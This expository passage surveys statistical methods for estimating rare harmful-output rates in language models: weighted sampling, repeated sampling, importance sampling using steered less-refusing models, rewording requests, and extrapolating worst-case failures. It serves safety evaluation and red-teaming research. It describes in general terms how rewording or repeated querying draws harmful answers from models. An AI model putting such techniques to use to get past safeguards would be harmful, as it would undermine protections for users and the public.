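This design gives a looser upper limit on the total than a plain random sample would. At 10 failures per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. If it contained exactly one, the upper limit for all traffic would be about 47 per 100,000, compared with about 70 here. Rankings are also affected. If a second model failed on 30 of the flagged prompts and none of the unflagged ones, its estimate would be 6 per 100,000, so it would seem safer than the first. Undetected failures in the unflagged traffic could easily reverse that order.

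The conversion also depends on knowing that the filter flags 1% of traffic. If it flagged 0.1%, the same 50 failures would contribute 1 per 100,000, and if it flagged 5%, they would contribute 50. No such figure is available for a hand-picked collection of past failures, such as Challenging Prompts. Many kinds of conversation also had no chance of entering the collection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

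Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which has run daily for over a year, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system gives each post a chance of selection that rises with its views and its risk score, then divides each result by that chance. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking posts some chance of selection. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. The system measures posts rather than a chatbot's replies, but it shows that the method is practical on a large scale. For language models, Williams and colleagues mention the method only as a possible addition to future versions of deployment simulation.

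Grading errors, which already matter for rare failures in a random sample, can ruin such an estimate. In the example above, a grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies would fail about five of the 5,000 unflagged prompts, adding 99 per 100,000 to an estimate of 10. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for anyone who has measured the grader's errors:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

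where f is the share of harmless items that the grader flags and r is the share of real violations that it catches. But when f is close to the measured rate, a small mistake in f makes a large difference to the result.

Testers can also search for whole categories of user query that lead a model to break its guidelines, as Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) do in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They look for categories general enough to turn up in real use, unlike the odd strings of text that automated attacks often produce. A developer could then measure what share of traffic falls into such a category and use that share as its weight.

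### Asking the same question thousands of times

Most benchmarks give each prompt to a model only once or a few times, but a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next. Angell and colleagues had five small open models answer each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT 10,000 times, without jailbreaks. They compared the results with each model's single most predictable answer to each request.

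| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking can depend on the number of samples per request. With few samples, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

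The last column is more relevant to a persistent attacker than to someone who asks once. Suppose model X has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing each time it is given any request, while model Y always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others. After 10,000 tries at each request, X will have failed at least once on about 86% of requests and Y on 1%. But for a user who asks each question once, Y fails 50 times as often as X.

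*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead uses repeated sampling to estimate the failure rate per response. Each model answered about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, three times each with randomness turned off and many more times at several levels of randomness. Models with similar scores in the three-answer test sometimes had substantially different failure rates in the larger one.

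The calculation assumes that every answer is independent, but Broadwater warns that shared conditions on a company's servers could break this assumption and make the results look more certain than they are. The study also counts gibberish as a failure, so a gap between two models may come partly from incoherence rather than harm. Repeating the same 90 prompts gives little evidence about how models respond to other prompts.

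### Estimating failures that sampling would miss

Repeated sampling becomes very expensive when a prompt fails once in a million tries. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues create this version by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the normal model is to produce it:

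weight = probability under the normal model / probability under the unsafe version.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the normal model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 answers to produce one failure on average.

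The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every kind of harmful answer that the normal one can. It also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. In tests on the same five models, estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the method is accurate for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

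Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A benchmark with one wording per request may therefore rank two models by which handles that wording better.

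*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum failure rate for a single prompt. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true failure rate, because any harmful branches the search misses would only add to it. This guarantee assumes that the grader is right and that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever the model writes next. A high minimum shows that the model often fails on that prompt, but a low one may only mean that the search missed harmful branches.

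These methods estimate the risk from one prompt at a time. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often randomly chosen prompts trigger a rare output. They used tiny models with one to four layers and counted a "failure" whenever a particular token was the model's top choice for the next word. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method they tested had to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

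Importance sampling worked best. It searches for inputs that trigger the output, then weights each by how common it is among the random inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding attacks could produce estimates this way, as long as the tester can calculate those weights. The weights are hard to calculate for a chatbot, because nobody has a formula for how likely a user is to type a given message.

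Their other approach works without finding a single failure. It splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, assumes that they vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The approach was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also studies single tokens, so these experiments are still far from covering harmful conversations.

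*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts lead to answers that waste computing power by running far too long. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and 20% of the final prompts produce answers over the length limit, the estimated probability that a random prompt will do so is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method needs only a model's answers, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models.

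The method can work with as few as 200 answers, but its prompts are strings of tokens generated by a random process. Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. They also found that the probabilities varied substantially with the random process, so a ranking based on one process may not hold for another.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict the worst failures among many thousands of prompts from a test of a few hundred. For each prompt, they measure the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then assume that the highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern:

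−ln(pₙ) = C × n^(−k),

where pₙ is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. They choose C and k to fit the ten most failure-prone prompts in the test, then calculate pₙ for a much larger n.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer could therefore anticipate harmful answers even if the test itself produced none.

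In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts in the test, had an average error of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

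To save computing power, this experiment measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, which is closer to real misuse. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could predict which of two models would write the more dangerous attack prompts for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same model. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. They are therefore of little use for separating two models with similar risks.

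The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. This assumption would fail if attackers changed tactics or users found new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts by using 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both groups, which would make the task easier than predicting results for new requests.

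None of these studies of rare failures compares its estimates with what happened after a model's release. Where the word "deployment" appears, it means a larger set of test prompts. Jones and colleagues explain that checking a forecast at real scale would take millions to billions of queries. Developers could check some forecasts against their own traffic, but the published evidence goes no further than deployment simulation, which OpenAI doesn't expect to work for such rare failures. As recently as October 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) described this kind of analysis as early-stage. The estimates are good reasons to investigate a prompt or delay a release, but a claim that a model fails only once in ten million conversations would need much stronger evidence.

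### Severity times likelihood

A failure rate treats a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equally bad. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail results. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In January 2026 the team proposed borrowing a standard measure from safety engineering:

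risk = severity × likelihood,

added up over the different kinds of failure. The likelihood should reflect how often each situation occurs in real use as well as how often the model fails in it. By this measure, Yu and colleagues calculate, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk.

The order of models can then depend on how much worse one considers a severe failure than a mild one. In this invented example, a mild failure counts as 1:

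| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failures per 100,000 responses | 50 | 30 |
| Severe failures per 100,000 responses | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Risk if a severe failure counts as 1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| Risk if a severe failure counts as 10,000 | 150 | 230 |

B is safer if a severe failure is less than 2,000 times as bad as a mild one, and A is safer if it is more than 2,000 times as bad. Reasonable people could disagree about how much worse a severe failure is, so a developer who publishes a combined score should also publish the weight given to each kind of failure.

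The likelihood of severe failures is an even bigger problem. Model A's rate of 0.01 per 100,000 is one in ten million, which ordinary sampling can hardly measure. If a million random responses contained no severe failures, the true rate could still be 0.3 per 100,000. With a weight of 10,000, that rate would add 3,000 to the risk score, compared with 50 from mild failures. Until someone can estimate such rates reliably, it would be better to report mild and severe failures separately, with an upper limit on the rate of severe ones.
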